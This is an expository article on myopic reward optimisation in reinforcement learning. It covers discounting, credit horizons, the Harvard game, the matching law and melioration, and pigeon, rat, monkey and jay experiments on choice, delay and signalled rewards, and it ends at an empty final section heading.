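# Myopic optimisation of immediate reward in reinforcement learning, and when it diverges from long-run return

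## Immediate reward, long-run return and a task that sets them against each other

In reinforcement learning, a learner tries actions and comes to favour the ones that were rewarded. Psychologists have studied this process in animals and people for more than a century, and computer scientists have built it into algorithms that train game-playing programs, robots and language models. Both fields usually measure success by the reward a learner collects over a long period. But an action can give more immediate reward than the alternatives while reducing the reward from every later action. A learner is myopic if it chooses, or learns, by immediate reward and ignores such later effects. It can stay myopic indefinitely, because the action it takes at each step does give the higher immediate reward.

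### The basic terms in one example

A person chooses every evening between going for a run and lying on the couch. The couch is more pleasant tonight, but a month of couch evenings leaves the person less fit, which makes running harder and (let us suppose) lying on the couch less enjoyable too. *Melioration as Rational Choice* (Sims, Neth and colleagues, 2013) introduces the problem with this example. *Melioration* (Herrnstein and Prelec, 1991) includes how often to exercise among the choices that people spread over time and predictably get wrong by their own standards.

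The standard vocabulary for such problems comes from computer science, and the usual reference is Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A reward is a number that the learner receives after an action, here a score for how good the evening was. The immediate reward is the score for tonight's choice only. The long-run return is the total or average score over the whole period that matters, including the effects of tonight's choice on later evenings. A policy is the rule the learner uses to choose, and it may involve chance, as in "run on two evenings out of three, picked at random".

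The state is the information about the situation, including past choices, that a policy can use to select an action. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto require the state to include everything about the past that affects the future. Current fitness would probably be a sufficient state for the runner, but tonight's weather would not, because two people in the same rain can have very different evenings ahead of them.

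An episode is the stretch of interaction over which a training method adds up reward. If the runner has signed up for a twelve-week programme and cares only about the total reward at the end, the programme is one episode, and a run on the last night has hardly any time to produce benefits that count towards that total.

Credit assignment means working out which earlier actions caused a later reward. If the runner feels strong one evening in March, for example, it means working out which evenings in January and February led to that. Learning methods often use a fixed rule that credits an action only with rewards that arrive within a certain number of later steps, called the credit horizon.

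Finally, a learner may care less about rewards the further off they are. The discount factor, written γ, is a number from 0 to 1 by which reward is multiplied for each step of delay, so that the discounted return is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

where R₁ is the immediate reward, R₂ the next one, and so on. With γ = 0.9 a pleasant evening a week later counts for a little under half of a pleasant evening now. With γ = 0 only R₁ survives, and this is the case for which the textbook uses the word "myopic". Myopia in this sense does no harm if each action affects nothing but its own reward, because picking the best reward every time then also gives the best total. It matters only where present choices change later rewards.

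### The Harvard game

Psychologists have reduced the evening dilemma to two buttons, in a task that they call the Harvard game. In the version that Sims and colleagues ran, a player makes 800 choices between a left and a right button on a screen, and each press pays either 2 cents or nothing. One button is the maximising option and the other the meliorating option, though the labels on the screen give no hint of this. The chance of payment depends on the player's own recent past. If n of the last 10 choices went to the maximising option, then

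- the maximising option pays with probability (2/3)(n/10);
- the meliorating option pays with probability 1/3 + (2/3)(n/10).

| Maximising choices among the last 10 | Maximising option pays | Meliorating option pays | Average per trial if the player keeps to this share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |

At every value of n, the meliorating option has the higher expected immediate reward, by exactly 1/3 of a payment. But a player who always chooses it drives n down to 0 and earns 1/3 of a payment per trial, while a player who always chooses the maximising option keeps n at 10 and earns 2/3. Over 800 trials, their expected earnings are $5.33 and $10.67 respectively.

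Mixing the two does not help. Both probabilities contain the term (2/3)(n/10), and a meliorating press simply adds 1/3 to it. Suppose a player gives a steady share m of choices to the maximising option. Then n/10 averages m, and the remaining share, 1 − m, collects the extra 1/3, so the average reward per trial is

(2/3)m + (1/3)(1 − m) = 1/3 + m/3.

This rises linearly from 1/3 to 2/3 as m goes from 0 to 1, so no intermediate value of m does better than pressing the maximising button every time.

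Neth, Sims and Gray (2006) do the same calculation for a single press in *Melioration Dominates Maximization*. Choosing the meliorating option instead of the other immediately gains the player 1/3 of a payment on average. It also lowers n by one for each of the next ten trials, which loses 1/15 of a payment per trial, or 2/3 in total. Each meliorating press therefore loses the player a net 1/3 of a payment on average. This loss is very hard to notice because it is spread over ten trials that each pay all or nothing, so it appears only as a 1/15 drop in the probability of payment.

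Because the cost is spread over later trials, the best choice also depends on how many trials are counted. In the last five trials of a game, too few remain for the cost to match the gain, so the best player switches to the meliorating button. For the same reason, as Neth and colleagues point out, constant meliorating looks better than constant maximising when only a block of ten trials is considered. The ten presses gain 10/3 in total, while only 45 of the instalments fall due inside the block, at a total cost of 3. For a learner whose episodes were that short, constant meliorating would beat constant maximising.

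### The matching law and melioration

The name of the losing button goes back to research on how animals divide their choices. Herrnstein (1961), in *Relative and absolute strength of response*, reported a regularity in pigeons that psychologists now call the matching law: the share of choices given to an option equals the share of reward obtained from it. Write B₁ and B₂ for the numbers of choices given to two options, and R₁ and R₂ for the total rewards obtained from them. The law is then

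B₁/(B₁ + B₂) = R₁/(R₁ + R₂).

If the learner uses both options, this is the same as R₁/B₁ = R₂/B₂, which means both options give the same average reward per choice.

Equal average rewards across actions do not generally indicate good play. Herrnstein's *Rational Choice Theory* (1990) describes a tennis player whose opponent has come to the net. The player can lob the ball over the opponent's head or hit a passing shot. A lob wins the point with probability 0.9 when it is a complete surprise and 0.1 when the opponent fully expects it. A passing shot wins with probability 0.4 as a complete surprise and 0.3 when fully expected. Most people Herrnstein asked proposed using whichever shot was currently working better and switching when the other overtook it. That rule leads to about two thirds lobs, at which point each shot wins about 37 times in 100. The best mixture is about 40% lobs, which wins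 about 44 points in 100 overall, even though lobs then succeed far more often than passing shots.

The lob is best left underused, even though it works so much better, because each extra lob makes all the others less surprising. *Matching and maximizing are two ends of a spectrum of policy* (Seung, 2004) expresses the general point in terms of derivatives. To maximise total reward, a learner that uses both options has to equalise the reward that a little more of each would add. Matching equalises the average reward from each, and the two conditions rarely coincide.

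The matching law is easy to confuse with probability matching. Suppose two buttons pay with fixed probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, whatever the player does. Probability matching means pressing them 70% and 30% of the time. The player then gets an average of 0.49 of a payment per trial from the first button and 0.09 from the second, so 84% of the reward comes from a button that gets 70% of the choices, which violates the matching law. Because the average reward per choice stays at 0.7 for the first button and 0.3 for the second, the law can hold only if the player settles on a single button.

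The matching law describes where behaviour ends up, and Herrnstein and William Vaughan proposed melioration as the process that leads there. In melioration, choices shift towards whichever option currently has the higher average reward per choice. The shifting stops when the averages are equal, as in the tennis example, or when only one option is still chosen. (Whether ignoring one's effect on later rewards must produce matching, and for which learning rules, is a mathematical question.) In the Harvard game, the averages differ by 1/3 under any steady random mixture, so melioration continues until the player uses only one button, which is the worse policy. The matching formula then holds trivially, because that button accounts for all of the choices and all of the reward. It would also hold for a player who always maximised, so the formula alone does not distinguish good play from bad in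 this game.

Melioration can also differ from taking the best next reward, because it compares averages, and an option's chance of reward at a particular moment can vary widely around its average. Prelec (1982) gives a case in which always choosing the option more likely to be rewarded at that moment means alternating strictly between the two, for an overall reward rate of 3.48. Matching gave 3.00, the lowest of the three rules compared. In the Harvard game, melioration and taking the best next reward lead to the same choice, because the meliorating button has both the higher average under any steady mixture and the higher chance of reward on every trial.

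### Three sources of short-sighted choice

Even 800 presses of the meliorating button do not show why someone chose it. *Utility Maximization and Melioration* (Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1993) describes melioration as underweighting or ignoring an "internality", an effect of one's own behaviour on oneself, by analogy with the externalities that fall on other people. The paper gives the later effects of a choice a weight μ, with μ = 1 for maximisation and μ = 0 for melioration. In the Harvard game, a meliorating press gains 1/3 now and loses 2/3 later, so anyone whose μ is below 1/2 will press the meliorating button.

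They then tentatively divide the possible causes of a low weight into motivational ones, mainly the discounting of delayed rewards, and cognitive ones, where a person is unaware of the later effect or does not know what to do about it. For learning algorithms, it helps to split the cognitive causes in two, because a learner can fail to connect a reward with the action that caused it, or can lack the information needed to make that connection. This gives three separate sources of short-sighted behaviour, and the Harvard game allows a fairly exact account of each.

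One is an objective that discounts later reward. A learner with this objective may understand the game perfectly and still prefer the meliorating button, because discounting reduces the value of the ten instalments of 1/15. When γ is below about 0.87, they add up to less than the immediate 1/3. The meliorating button is then the optimal choice for that objective, so more practice or better information would not change the learner's choice.

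When the credit horizon is too short, the objective may give later rewards full weight, but the learning process credits each press only with the rewards of the next few trials. Over five later trials, the instalments add up to exactly 1/3, so the two buttons look equally good. The maximising button looks better only from the sixth. Neth and colleagues found about the same threshold in a simulated learner, which learned to maximise only when it took in sequences of six or more choices. Seung calls the credit horizon the "consequential horizon", and in a learning algorithm the designer sets it.

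The remaining source is a state that omits past choices. Many learning methods judge an action by its immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next state. If the state doesn't include the last ten presses, the next state looks the same whichever button the learner chooses. Its estimated value then cancels out when the learner compares the buttons, leaving only the immediate difference of 1/3, so a learner with γ close to 1 meliorates as readily as one with γ = 0. Sims and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work in which an incorrect representation of the state leads to melioration under a fairly broad class of learning rules.

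A missing state seriously harms some learning methods but has little effect on others. Apart from the last few trials, the best policy in the Harvard game is to press the same button every time, which takes no memory. A learner that never sees n can still discover this policy if it credits each press with the rewards that actually follow over the next ten trials.

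## Animal experiments on dividing choices between options

Much of the evidence for the matching law comes from hungry pigeons pecking at two keys for grain. Whether matching reduces the food a pigeon gets depends on the schedule, which is the rule that connects its pecks with rewards. On a variable-ratio schedule every response has the same probability of reward, as on a slot machine, so twice as many pecks earn twice as much food. On a variable-interval schedule a timer makes a reward available after an irregular interval, and the reward then waits until the animal's next response collects it. Because the timer limits the supply, an animal that returns reasonably often gets hardly any more food from extra pecks. Schedules are concurrent if the animal can choose between them at any moment. An interval timer then keeps running while the animal is busy with the other option.

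### Herrnstein's pigeons

In Herrnstein's 1961 experiment, three pigeons could peck a red key on the left or a white key on the right, which delivered food on concurrent interval schedules. Each successful peck gave four seconds' access to grain. Herrnstein varied how the food was split between the keys while holding the combined rate at one reward every 1.5 minutes. The average intervals were 3 minutes on both keys, 2.25 and 4.5 minutes, 1.8 and 9 minutes, or 1.5 minutes on one key with no food on the other, so one key supplied about 50%, 67%, 83% or 100% of the food. A pigeon stayed on each pair of schedules for 16 to 45 sessions of roughly 90 minutes, and only the last five sessions counted. Each key's share of the pecks in those sessions came within about 8% of its share of the food, and the differences followed no regular pattern.

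The close fit in the 1961 data depended partly on the experimenter's choice of a penalty for switching. For 1.5 seconds after each change of key, no peck could produce food. Without the penalty, two of the pigeons gave only 50% and 56% of their pecks to a key that supplied about 66% of their food. Herrnstein thought this happened because the first peck after a switch sometimes produced food, which rewarded switching itself and pushed the pigeons towards an even split. Herrnstein also expected that a longer penalty might make their preference for the richer key stronger than matching predicts.

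Herrnstein's original explanation of matching, in 1961, did not involve melioration. He thought that pigeons pecked each key at a rate proportional to the food rate on that key, without comparing the keys. If the constant of proportionality is the same for both keys, the ratio of peck rates equals the ratio of food rates, which is matching. But, as Herrnstein pointed out, animals working on a single key don't show this proportionality.

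### Where matching is free and where it is expensive

The case in which matching earned the least of three rules comes from Prelec (1982), in *Matching, Maximizing, and the Hyperbolic Reinforcement Feedback Function*, and its details make it possible to calculate what matching costs. On every trial the animal chooses one of two options. Option B works like an interval schedule: on each trial a reward becomes available with probability 0.02, unless one is already waiting, and it stays until the animal next chooses B. If the animal chooses B at random on a share p of trials, its average reward per choice of B is

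0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98p).

The more often the animal visits B, the less it finds there per visit. Differentiating the total reward from B with respect to how often the animal chooses it shows that each additional choice adds the square of the average reward per choice. If B yields an average of 0.03 rewards per choice, each additional choice adds only 0.0009, because a later visit would anyway have collected most of the food it finds.

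If the other option also runs on an interval schedule, with its own setting, the same relation holds for it. The two averages are then equal exactly when the two added rewards are equal, so matching is the best random mixture. If the other option is instead Prelec's option A, which is rewarded with a constant probability of 0.03, like a ratio schedule, each additional choice of A adds the full 0.03. The mixture that makes the averages equal is then far from the best one.

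| Share of choices given to B | Rewards per 100 trials, other option on an interval schedule (0.01 per trial) | Rewards per 100 trials, other option on a ratio schedule (0.03 per choice) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.69 | 4.39 |
| 50% | 2.95 | 3.46 |
| 66% | 2.96 | 3.00 |
| 90% | 2.91 | 2.30 |

Matching means giving B about two thirds of choices in both columns. With two interval schedules, matching is the best random mixture, although giving B anywhere from 50% to 90% of choices does nearly as well. A fixed sequence of choices can do slightly better than any random mixture, so Gallistel's *Deconstructing the Law of Effect* describes matching on such schedules as not quite optimal, but too close to optimal for the difference to matter in practice. With an interval and a ratio schedule, the best policy is to choose A twelve times and then B once, which yields 4.55 rewards per 100 trials. Matching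 yields about a third less than this.

Herrnstein's pigeons could therefore have been maximising. Experiments with two ratio schedules don't settle the question either. In *Maximizing and matching on concurrent ratio schedules*, Herrnstein and Loveland (1975) found that pigeons usually maximised by choosing only the option that required fewer responses per reward, but exclusive choice also satisfies the matching law. The informative experiments combine an interval schedule with a ratio schedule.

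### Interval schedules against ratio schedules

Herrnstein and Heyman (1979), in *Is matching compatible with reinforcement maximization on concurrent variable interval variable ratio?*, gave four pigeons this combination. A maximising pigeon would respond mostly on the ratio schedule and occasionally visit the interval schedule to collect any reward that had become available. The pigeons approximately matched instead, though they deviated towards the interval schedule in time spent and towards the ratio schedule in number of pecks.

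A pigeon that gets less food than it could may still be maximising if it also values rest. On a ratio schedule, food depends on how many times the pigeon pecks, whereas on an interval schedule it can rest between pecks and lose little food. Green, Rachlin and Hanson, in *Matching and Maximizing with Concurrent Ratio‐Interval Schedules*, argued that the value of this leisure partly offsets the lost food and confounds the standard test. John Staddon had likewise proposed that animals maximise a broader value that includes time spent resting and responding as well as food.

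Heyman and Herrnstein (1986), in *More on concurrent interval-ratio schedules*, removed the difference in effort between the options by using clocks to control the food on both. A single peck moved the pigeon from one option to the other. One clock ran only while the pigeon was on its option, so food there rose in proportion to the time the pigeon spent there, as on a ratio schedule. The other clock ran continuously, but the pigeon had to be on that clock's option to receive the food.

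Herrnstein's 1990 review describes how two of these pigeons responded to one change of schedule. Under the new settings, a maximising bird would spend no time on the option with the continuous clock, while a meliorating bird would spend almost all its time there. Because of the previous condition, the birds began close to the maximum, spending a quarter of their time or less on that option. Over several weeks of daily sessions they shifted more of their time to it, and their food rate fell almost steadily, by more than a third in total. Across the whole experiment, the pigeons earned less food than if they had divided their time at random. It is hard to see what they gained in exchange, which makes this the strongest evidence against maximisation from schedules of this kind.

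Something similar may happen in the wild. Herrnstein cites field observations of pied wagtails near Oxford, whose food supply resembles an interval schedule combined with a ratio schedule. The birds spent too much time on the source they needed to visit only occasionally.

The case against maximisation is stronger than the case that animals follow matching as a rule. In the simulations of *Matching and Maximizing on Concurrent Variable-Interval, Variable-Ratio Schedules*, matching appeared whatever preference the simulated animal had. The right-hand column of the table gives some idea why. An animal that gives B half of its choices gets 57% of its reward there, and one that gives B 90% gets 87%. Both look like approximate matchers because the ratio schedule gives reward in proportion to the choices it receives, which brings the reward shares closer to the choice shares. A near-maximiser would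 still stand out, at least in this simple model, because an animal that gives B 10% of its choices gets 39% of its reward there.

### Vaughan's experiment and its replication

A more direct test is to change the payoffs so that melioration leads an animal away from a good division of its time. Vaughan's *Melioration, matching, and maximization* (1981) did this with pigeons choosing between two keys. In the first condition, melioration and maximisation both predicted that the birds would spend between 12.5% and 25% of their time on the right key, and they did. In the second, melioration predicted a move to between 75% and 87.5%, while maximisation required the birds not to shift towards the locally richer key. They spent more time on that key, and their overall reward fell.

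In *Melioration revisited*, Bland, Cowie and colleagues (2018) identified two gaps in this evidence. Vaughan had not shown that the shift could be reversed and repeated, and had not reported choices within sessions, so the birds might have been responding to something that changed more slowly than the current difference between the keys. Bland and colleagues repeated the conditions with new pigeons and examined behaviour within sessions. Most of the birds followed the local reward rates each time these changed. The within-session data suggest that pigeons move to the locally richer key, even when this reduces their overall reward, provided they can tell the two local rates apart.

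### Undermatching

Animals often choose the richer option less than the matching law predicts, which psychologists call undermatching. *Entropy-based metrics for predicting choice behavior based on local response to reward* (Trepka, Spitmaan and colleagues, 2021) analysed about 189,000 choices by 16 mice and 88,000 by four monkeys, in tasks where the better option changed without warning. Both species undermatched, by amounts that varied widely between blocks of trials.

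Undermatching affects reward differently in the two tasks. Uncollected rewards stayed available to the mice, as on an interval schedule, so an occasional visit to the worse side could be worthwhile. The monkeys chose between pictures whose reward probabilities, such as 0.8 and 0.2, stayed fixed until they reversed, so every choice of the worse picture lost reward on average. Some of this loss was unavoidable, since a monkey could discover a reversal only by choosing a picture and seeing what happened.

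Trepka and colleagues found that the best predictor of undermatching in both species was how consistently the animal stayed or switched after choosing the worse option and getting nothing. They quantified this consistency with entropy measures, one of which alone explained 50% of the variation in matching among the mice and 41% among the monkeys. This links undermatching to trial-by-trial reactions but does not explain why an animal would react that way.

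One possible reason animals undermatch is that they learn over several timescales at once. An estimate based on the last few trials adapts quickly but is noisy, because a few chance rewards can skew it. An estimate based on thousands of trials is steady but out of date. If each option is the better one about equally often, the long-run estimate will be close to 50:50, and mixing it in pulls choices towards an even split. Suppose the richer option currently supplies 80% of the reward and the long-run estimate has a weight of 0.3. The animal then gives that option 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% = 71% of its choices. It undermatches, but its choices also fluctuate less, which can outweigh the bias in a changing environment.

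Two monkeys choosing between coloured targets behaved as this account predicts. Rewards stayed available until collected, and the relative reward rates changed about every 100 trials. The monkeys undermatched more when they were averaging over longer stretches of experience, and they collected a larger fraction of the available reward when they undermatched more. If undermatching were simply an error, it should have reduced the fraction they collected.

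A limit on policy complexity would have a similar effect. Policy complexity is the amount of information that an animal's choices carry about the state, in this case about which option is currently richer. An animal that can use only a little of this information has to behave much the same way in every block, so if the options take turns at being richer, it will again split its choices close to 50:50. The two explanations have different implications for the effects of practice and memory load, but undermatching alone is consistent with both.

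### Is melioration the mechanism?

The most serious challenge to melioration concerns speed. A meliorating animal has to try a division of its time, find out which option is rewarding it at a higher rate, and shift a little towards that option, so it can reach a distant division only by passing through the ones between. Gallistel and three collaborators tested this on rats that held down either of two levers for rewarding brain stimulation. Both levers ran on interval schedules, with reward rates in ratios from 9:1 to 1:9, and the pair of schedules changed once without warning during each two-hour session.

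In more than 100 such changes, the rats often went from one stable division to a very different one in fewer than five cycles of visits to both levers. They reacted about as soon as a statistical procedure applied to the same rewards could find any appreciable evidence of a change. Gallistel concludes that matching is a fixed, probably innate policy. On this account, the rat estimates each lever's income, which is its reward per unit of total time, including time spent away from that lever. It then divides its time in proportion to the incomes. Learning changes only the estimates, so behaviour can change as abruptly as they do.

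Gallistel also argues from the length of visits that animals don't simply go wherever the next reward is more likely. Their probability of leaving an option stays constant throughout a visit. On an interval schedule, the neglected option becomes more likely to give a reward the longer it is left, so animals following that rule should become more likely to leave as a visit goes on.

The rats' speed is difficult to reconcile with melioration, at least in any version that averages over a long window. But the two pigeons in the 1986 experiment took weeks to drift to their worse division of choices, which a fast fixed policy does not obviously explain. In Prelec's example, an animal that starts by giving B 20% of its choices, and repeatedly resets that share to B's share of income, gives B more than 60% after four adjustments. The rats had experienced frequent unannounced changes, which give a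 learner good reason to discard old evidence quickly, whereas the pigeons' schedules stayed the same for weeks. The two experiments may reflect different processes.

Neither process takes account of how the division of choices affects total reward, and both settle at matching. Measurements of settled behaviour therefore cannot distinguish them, so the evidence about mechanism comes from transitions. Settled behaviour also does not show whether the short-sightedness comes from discounting (delay strongly affects animals' choices), a short credit horizon or the lack of a usable record of past choices.

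Some evidence supports the last of these. In one procedure, pigeons could earn food only while their share of choices differed from their share of rewards by a required amount, and a blue light came on whenever they fell short. With the light, training could move the pigeons away from matching without any apparent limit, and the overall reward rate predicted their choices where the relative rate did not. The light gave the pigeons information about their own recent behaviour that they would have to work out for themselves on ordinary schedules.

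## Animal experiments with delayed and uncertain rewards

The pigeons that gave up food in the experiments on dividing choices did so because their choices changed how much food each option gave. An animal can also lose food when the rewards are fixed, if it has to choose between a small reward soon and a larger one later. In *The Adaptive Nature of Impulsivity*, Stevens and Stephens (2010) call choosing the smaller, sooner reward impulsive when the larger, later one would give a higher long-run rate of food intake.

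Animals can lose much of the food available to them by choosing a smaller, sooner reward. *Reassessing intertemporal choice* (Carter, Pedersen and McCullough, 2015) cites three experiments in which the later option gave three times as much food. Rats chose it 20% of the time and pigeons 3%. In one of the pigeon experiments, the birds got 34.6% of the food they could have had.

### Preference reversal and the hyperbolic formula

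Rachlin and Green (1972), in *Commitment, Choice and Self-Control*, let pigeons choose between 2 seconds of access to grain immediately and 4 seconds of access after a 4-second delay. The birds always took the immediate grain. Rachlin and Green then added an earlier choice between two keys. After T seconds, one key led to the same pair of options and the other led only to the larger, delayed reward. When T was short, the pigeons chose the key that kept both options available, then took the smaller reward. When T was long, they chose the other key, which committed them to the larger reward.

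Exponential discounting, the kind produced by the discount factor in machine learning, cannot explain this reversal. Adding T seconds to both options multiplies both values by the same number, so whichever was worth more before is still worth more. The hyperbolic formula does allow a reversal:

V = A/(1 + kD).

V is the present value of the reward to the animal, A is its amount, D is the delay until it arrives, and k sets how steeply value falls with delay. With k = 1 per second, the immediate 2 seconds of grain are worth 2 and the delayed 4 seconds are worth 4/5. Adding 10 seconds to both delays changes the values to 2/11 and 4/15, so the larger reward is now worth more. The preference switches when the added delay, T, is 3 seconds.

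Mazur's adjusting-delay method (1987) can distinguish the two kinds of discounting. The experimenter fixes both amounts and one of the delays, then adjusts the other delay until the animal chooses the two options equally often. Repeating this with different fixed delays gives a line whose slope depends on the form of discounting, as *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* explains. Suppose one reward is twice the size of the other. For an exponential discounter, the larger reward is worth the same fixed number of extra seconds however long the smaller one takes, so the slope is 1. Setting the two hyperbolic values equal gives

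D(larger) = 2 × D(smaller) + 1/k,

which has a slope of 2. According to Stevens and Stephens, Mazur's data led to broad acceptance of the hyperbolic form.

The same method gives a k for each animal. In *Developmental telomere attrition predicts impulsive decision-making in adult starlings*, the birds chose between one pellet after 1 second and five pellets after an adjustable delay x. Setting the values of the two options equal gives k = 4/(x − 5), so a starling that was indifferent at 25 seconds would have a k of 0.2 per second. But k is fitted to choices the bird has already made, and as Stevens and Stephens point out, the hyperbolic formula describes how animals choose without explaining why.

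### The same choices without discounting

Suppose an animal can have 2 units of food after 5 seconds or 4 units after 15 seconds. Either way, it must then wait 60 seconds before it can choose again.

| | 2 units after 5 s | 4 units after 15 s |
|---|---|---|
| Food per second before delivery | 2/5 = 0.40 | 4/15 = 0.27 |
| Food per second overall | 2/65 = 0.031 | 4/75 = 0.053 |

An animal that chooses by the reward rate before delivery takes the smaller reward every time and gets about 111 units an hour instead of the 192 it could have had. It can make this mistake without valuing later food any less, just by leaving the 60-second wait out of its calculation. The smaller reward would be the better choice if the wait were shorter than 5 seconds, so an animal that counted less than a twelfth of the wait would still choose wrongly.

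This error is hard to tell apart from discounting. If the wait lasts W seconds, the overall rate is A/(W + D). Multiplying every rate by W doesn't change how the options rank, and it gives A/(1 + D/W), which is the hyperbolic formula with k = 1/W. An animal that counted the full 60 seconds and maximised its food would therefore look like a hyperbolic discounter with a k of 1/60 per second. One that acted as if the wait lasted 1 second would appear to have a k of 1 per second.

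Sutlief, Walters and colleagues (2025), in *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making*, develop this idea in a more general model that includes rewards the animal could earn elsewhere. They show that hyperbolic discounting, and preferences that switch as delays change, are consistent with maximising the rate of reward. They attribute animals' errors to giving too little weight to time spent outside the option being considered.

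### Monkeys and the wait after a reward

Choosing the smaller reward can be advantageous if it makes the next trial start sooner. Experimenters usually remove this advantage by adding a longer delay after the smaller reward, so that all trials last the same time. The larger reward then gives more food per second, whatever the other timings are. The correction works only if the animal accounts for the added delay.

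Blanchard, Pearson and Hayden (2013), in *Postreward delays and systematic biases in measures of animal temporal discounting*, tested whether monkeys account for the delay after a reward. In the standard version of their task, the delays before and after the reward added up to 6 seconds. In another version, both options had the same delay after the reward, which they set between 0 and 10 seconds. They fitted the monkeys' choices with a model that maximises the rate of reward but lets the assumed delay after the reward differ from the real one. The fitted delay was always shorter than the real one.

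The monkeys did not ignore that delay completely. Their apparent discounting changed with its length, which should not happen if they were simply valuing a reward less the longer it took to arrive. However, misjudged time may not fully explain their behaviour. In *Rationalizing Decision-Making*, Namboodiri and colleagues (2014) object that animals time intervals much more accurately in other tasks than this explanation requires. They also note that earlier experiments found a less clear effect of the time between trials.

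*Rational inattention and tonic dopamine* contains a possible answer to the first objection. If precise timing takes effort, an animal should time most precisely when it has the most control over the outcome, which is before the reward. Its estimate of the delay after the reward would then be less precise and too short, even if the animal is good at timing in general.

Pearson, Hayden and Platt (2010), in *Explicit Information Reduces Discounting Behavior in Monkeys*, found that monkeys discounted less when they could see how long the delay after the reward would be. This is difficult to explain if the monkeys simply cared less about later rewards, since the information changed neither the amounts nor the delays. It fits better with the monkeys failing to connect their choice with the time that passes after the food arrives. In reinforcement learning terms, the credit horizon would end, or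 nearly end, when the food arrives.

### Leaving a food patch

If animals mainly count the time until their next food, their choices should depend on which delays come before that food. Stephens and Anderson (2001) tested this by offering blue jays the same amounts and delays in two arrangements, which Gomes-Ng, Gray and Cowie (2024) describe in *Pigeons’ (Columba livia) Intertemporal Choice in Binary-Choice and Patch-Leaving Contexts*. In the choice version, a jay waited 30, 60 or 90 seconds and then chose between two pellets after 5 or 50 seconds and four pellets after 60 or 90 seconds. In the patch version, every visit began with the shorter delay and two pellets. The jay could then stay for the rest of the longer delay and get two more, or leave and start the next wait. Staying was equivalent to choosing the larger reward in the choice version, and leaving was equivalent to choosing the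 smaller one.

The jays chose the larger reward more often in the patch version than in the choice version. *Optimal Short-Sighted Rules* (Bourgeois-Gironde, 2012) reports that when the first two pellets took 50 seconds, the length of the wait between trials did not affect their choices. It would not have affected a jay maximising food per second either, because the larger reward gave more food per second at every wait tested. The 5-second condition is more informative because the better option depended on the wait. The smaller reward was better with a 30-second wait and the larger with a 90-second wait, so a maximising jay would choose the larger reward more often as the wait lengthened. The jays did this in the patch version, but in the choice version they chose the larger reward less often as the wait lengthened.

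Stephens and Anderson proposed that the jays used the same short-sighted rule in both versions, choosing whichever option gave the most food per second up to the next food. The worked example shows how this rule can succeed in a patch. An animal that has just received its first 2 units can stay 10 seconds for 2 more, a rate of 0.2 per second. If it leaves, the next 2 units take 65 seconds, a rate of 0.031. The rule therefore makes it stay, which also gives the higher long-run return.

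The rule gives the right answer for any amounts and delays in this arrangement. A long visit is a short visit plus some extra food for some extra time, so it raises the overall rate exactly when the extra food comes faster than the food from repeated short visits. An animal following the rule makes this same comparison. The wait between trials now matters to the animal because it comes before the next food.

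Stephens and McLinn (2003), in *Choice and context*, later found that the single rule could not account for jays' choices in both arrangements, and concluded that any common rule was probably more complex. In a second experiment, they varied how a fixed total delay was divided between travelling to a patch and searching in it. They found no sign that the division mattered, so the jays may well have treated travel and search as one delay.

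Monkeys also do better in patch-leaving tasks than in standard choice tasks. In *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task*, Blanchard and Hayden (2015) gave four rhesus monkeys a mix of patch-leaving decisions and standard choices in the same sessions. Equations for optimal foraging, with no parameters fitted to the data, described the patch decisions well. The hyperbolic k estimated from each monkey's standard choices described them poorly, and daily changes in patience on one task were unrelated to changes on the other. If k measured a general attitude to delay, it should have predicted the same animal's patch decisions in the same sessions.

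Gomes-Ng and colleagues found a different reason for apparent patience in pigeons. Six birds chose between two helpings of grain after 5, 30 or 55 seconds and four helpings after 60 seconds. They preferred the smaller reward in the choice version and, with one exception, stayed for the larger one in the patch version. But the pigeons still stayed when the experimenters rearranged the patch so that staying led to the smaller reward, even when both rewards took 60 seconds. Leaving turned on a light that meant 40 seconds without food, which the birds may have been avoiding.

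The pigeon experiment also shows that the word "impulsive" can be misleading. With 40 seconds between trials, and leaving out eating time, two helpings after a 5-second delay gave the birds about 2.7 helpings a minute, against 2.4 for the larger reward, so their almost exclusive preference for the smaller reward was correct. When the delay to the smaller reward was 30 seconds, it gave only 1.7 helpings a minute, and the same preference got them less food than the larger reward would have.

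### Early signals of an unlikely reward

Pigeons will also give up food when both options take equally long. In a task associated with Stagner and Zentall (2010), one option gives food on 20% of trials and the other on 50%. After choosing the 20% option, the bird immediately sees one of two 10-second signals, one always followed by food and the other never. The signals after the 50% option also last 10 seconds but leave the outcome uncertain. According to *Inhibition and paradoxical choice*, pigeons and starlings prefer the 20% option, as rats sometimes do. A bird that always chose it would get 60% less food than one that always chose the other.

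Most explanations start from the idea that the birds ignore the signal for no food. They would then be comparing a signal for certain food with a signal for a 50% chance, and the rarity of the better signal would have little effect on their choice. Smith, Bailey and colleagues (2016), in *Suboptimal Choice in Pigeons*, tested this by making the better signal rarer. It followed 50% of choices of the informative option at first, then 25%, and finally 12.5%, while the alternative still gave food half the time. The pigeons continued to strongly prefer the informative option, even when it gave only a quarter as much food as the alternative.

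Zentall (2021), in *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, cites an experiment in which some pigeons preferred an option that signalled food on half of trials to one that signalled it on every trial. Both signals meant certain food, so a bird that compared only their values should have been indifferent. The SiGN ("signal for good news") model, which McDevitt, Pisklak and colleagues (2024) use to study such preferences in *Temporal context effects on suboptimal choice*, could explain this result. In the model, a food signal is good news if food was uncertain beforehand, but it adds nothing after a choice that always leads to food. This doesn't explain why only some of the birds had the preference.

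Some experiments vary the amount of food as well as its probability. Zentall describes pigeons choosing between a 20% chance of ten pellets, signalled by a coloured light, and three pellets every time. The pigeons preferred the gamble, even though it yields only two pellets on average. *Gambling-like behavior in pigeons* isolates the effect of the light. Pigeons chose between one guaranteed pellet and a chance of four, and the experimenters lowered that chance in stages from 100% to 6.25%. Below 25%, the gamble gives less food on average than the guaranteed pellet. The birds were more willing to take the risk when a signal appeared only on winning trials than when the signal was unrelated to the outcome.

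The birds in these experiments lose reward because they respond to what a good signal means when it appears and give too little weight to the trials without one. Discounting would not produce this preference, because every reward in the standard task arrives after the same 10-second delay.

### Where the same rules do well

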